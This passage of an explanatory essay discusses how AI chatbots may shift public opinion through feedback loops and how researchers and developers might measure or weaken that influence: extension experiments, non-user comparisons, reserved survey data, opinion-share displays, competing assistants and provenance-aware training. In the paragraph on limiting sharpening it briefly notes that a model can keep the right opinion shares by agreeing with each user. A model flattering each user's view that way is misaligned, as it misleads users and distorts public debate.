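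Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that, in the extension experiment, consistently moving the top result down distorted its traffic by up to 66%. To illustrate what this could mean for one website, they assume that 80% of its search visitors came from Google and that 70% of those arrived while the site ranked in the top two. If the effect was a fifth smaller than the maximum, Google could influence about 30% of the traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66). They also note that performative power limits how much a company can gain by steering people instead of learning about them, so a company without performative power can gain only by learning about people.

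The same approach could work for chatbots, as Qiu and colleagues proposed. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to field experiments with extensions, describes how an extension reads a page, changes the selected content and adds new elements. In a chatbot study, the added element could be a survey question. In *SearchLog* (2026), Spina and Trippas present an extension that records people's search queries, their clicks and the AI-generated summaries they see, but they designed it for laboratory sessions.

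An opinion study would be harder than a study of clicks, because a click happens within seconds and an opinion may change over months. Volunteers who install a browser extension for the study may be unusual, and many people use chatbots through phone apps, where the extension wouldn't work. Researchers would also need consent to alter people's political information, and telling participants might make them wary.

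### People who rarely use the model

Comparing users with people who rarely use chatbots could give a misleading estimate of the model's influence, because people choose whether to use a chatbot. The groups may differ in age, education and politics, and news may affect them differently. So if support for the charge rose from 60% to 66% among users and stayed at 60% among the others, the chatbot might not have caused the whole six-point difference.

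Non-users talk to users, so their opinions may shift too, as in the network model. Comparing the two groups would then understate the effect. A developer could reduce this problem by releasing a new version in some cities before others, since most conversations are probably with people nearby. Opinion in those cities would need to have followed similar trends beforehand, and the method would miss any influence that spreads through national media.

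### Weakening the loop

Developers could set aside survey data from people with little exposure to the model and mix it into the target. Suppose people keep the opinions they pick up, λ is 0.3, and support has risen from 60% to 66%. If half of the target came from unexposed people whose support remained at 60%, the gap would shrink by 15% per round and halve in a little over four rounds. If only a tenth of the target came from them, halving the gap would take about 23 rounds.

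However, calibrating to non-users would give a small and unusual group influence over everyone else, much as people who never change their minds have in the voter model. If non-users were mostly older residents and only 50% of them supported the charge, the model would pull the whole city towards 50%. Surveys of people who avoid the technology are also expensive. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) presents a training method that reduces the need for real survey data by up to 69%, by relying on what a language model has learned about how opinions differ between groups. The model may have learned this from text by people whom earlier models had influenced, so using less real data could bring the loop back. The same applies to Wu and colleagues' Demographic Pluralism method, which uses no survey answers. Nobody seems to have tested reserved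 survey data in a loop with people. The nearest evidence is the simulations in which a large enough share of real images kept rare kinds of image from disappearing.

Limiting sharpening would preserve minority answers and the randomness that measurement needs. Developers have methods for this, but researchers have tested their effects only on models' answers, not on users' opinions. The closest evidence from people is the experiment in which a model trained on feedback made essays more alike, while a base model did not. The available methods reduce a model's general ability somewhat, and a model that reproduces public opinion faithfully also repeats common opinions that are harmful or wrong. Limiting sharpening also doesn't help if the model keeps the right shares by agreeing with each user.

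An assistant could also give users the opinion shares with its answer, so that someone who hears a no doesn't mistake it for the majority view. Researchers have tested such figures on people, as in the Riyadh experiment and the studies of polls, but not combined with a chatbot's arguments. The figures could start a bandwagon, like the published forecast in the ballot example. An untested variant would show both 66% from the current poll and 45% from the deliberative one, so users could see that informed residents had disagreed with the majority.

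Economic theory partly supports offering several different assistants. In a model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, a monopoly has the most performative power, and two companies with interchangeable services have none, because users leave any company that makes them worse off. But a user who doesn't notice her opinion shifting has no reason to leave, and if the assistants all lean the same way, switching changes little. The six models in the *DeliberationBench* experiment moved opinions in much the same way, although they came from different companies and users rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

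Assistants with deliberately different roles may do better. The experiment with two assistants found weak evidence of this for essays, though not for beliefs. But people may choose the assistant that agrees with them. If each developer then fitted its model to its own users, supporters and opponents of the charge would each hear mostly their own side.

The most recent proposal is to track where evidence came from, so that a model doesn't count repetition as new information. Huang and colleagues used a training method that made two small models less sensitive to repetition, and checked in October 2026 that it hadn't made them ignore everything. They compared pairs of reports with the same author and the same finding, where one repeated an old observation and the other introduced a new one. On a scale where 1 is the correct distinction, the models scored 0.03 and 0.07 after ordinary training,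 treating the two reports almost identically, and 0.78 and 0.77 after the new training.

They also simulated a loop in which a model's confidence determined how often its conclusion came back to it, with a formula standing in for people. If trust starts at 0.8, three simulated people repeat the model's conclusion in the next round when it is 90% confident, but only one does when it is 30% confident. After three rounds, the new training had reduced the drift and the other errors they measured by 65% to 91%. This result shows what happens to the model if people behave like the formula.

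To use the method on real opinions, a developer would have to record which users had heard a claim from the assistant and whom they repeated it to. Most people would reasonably object to that.
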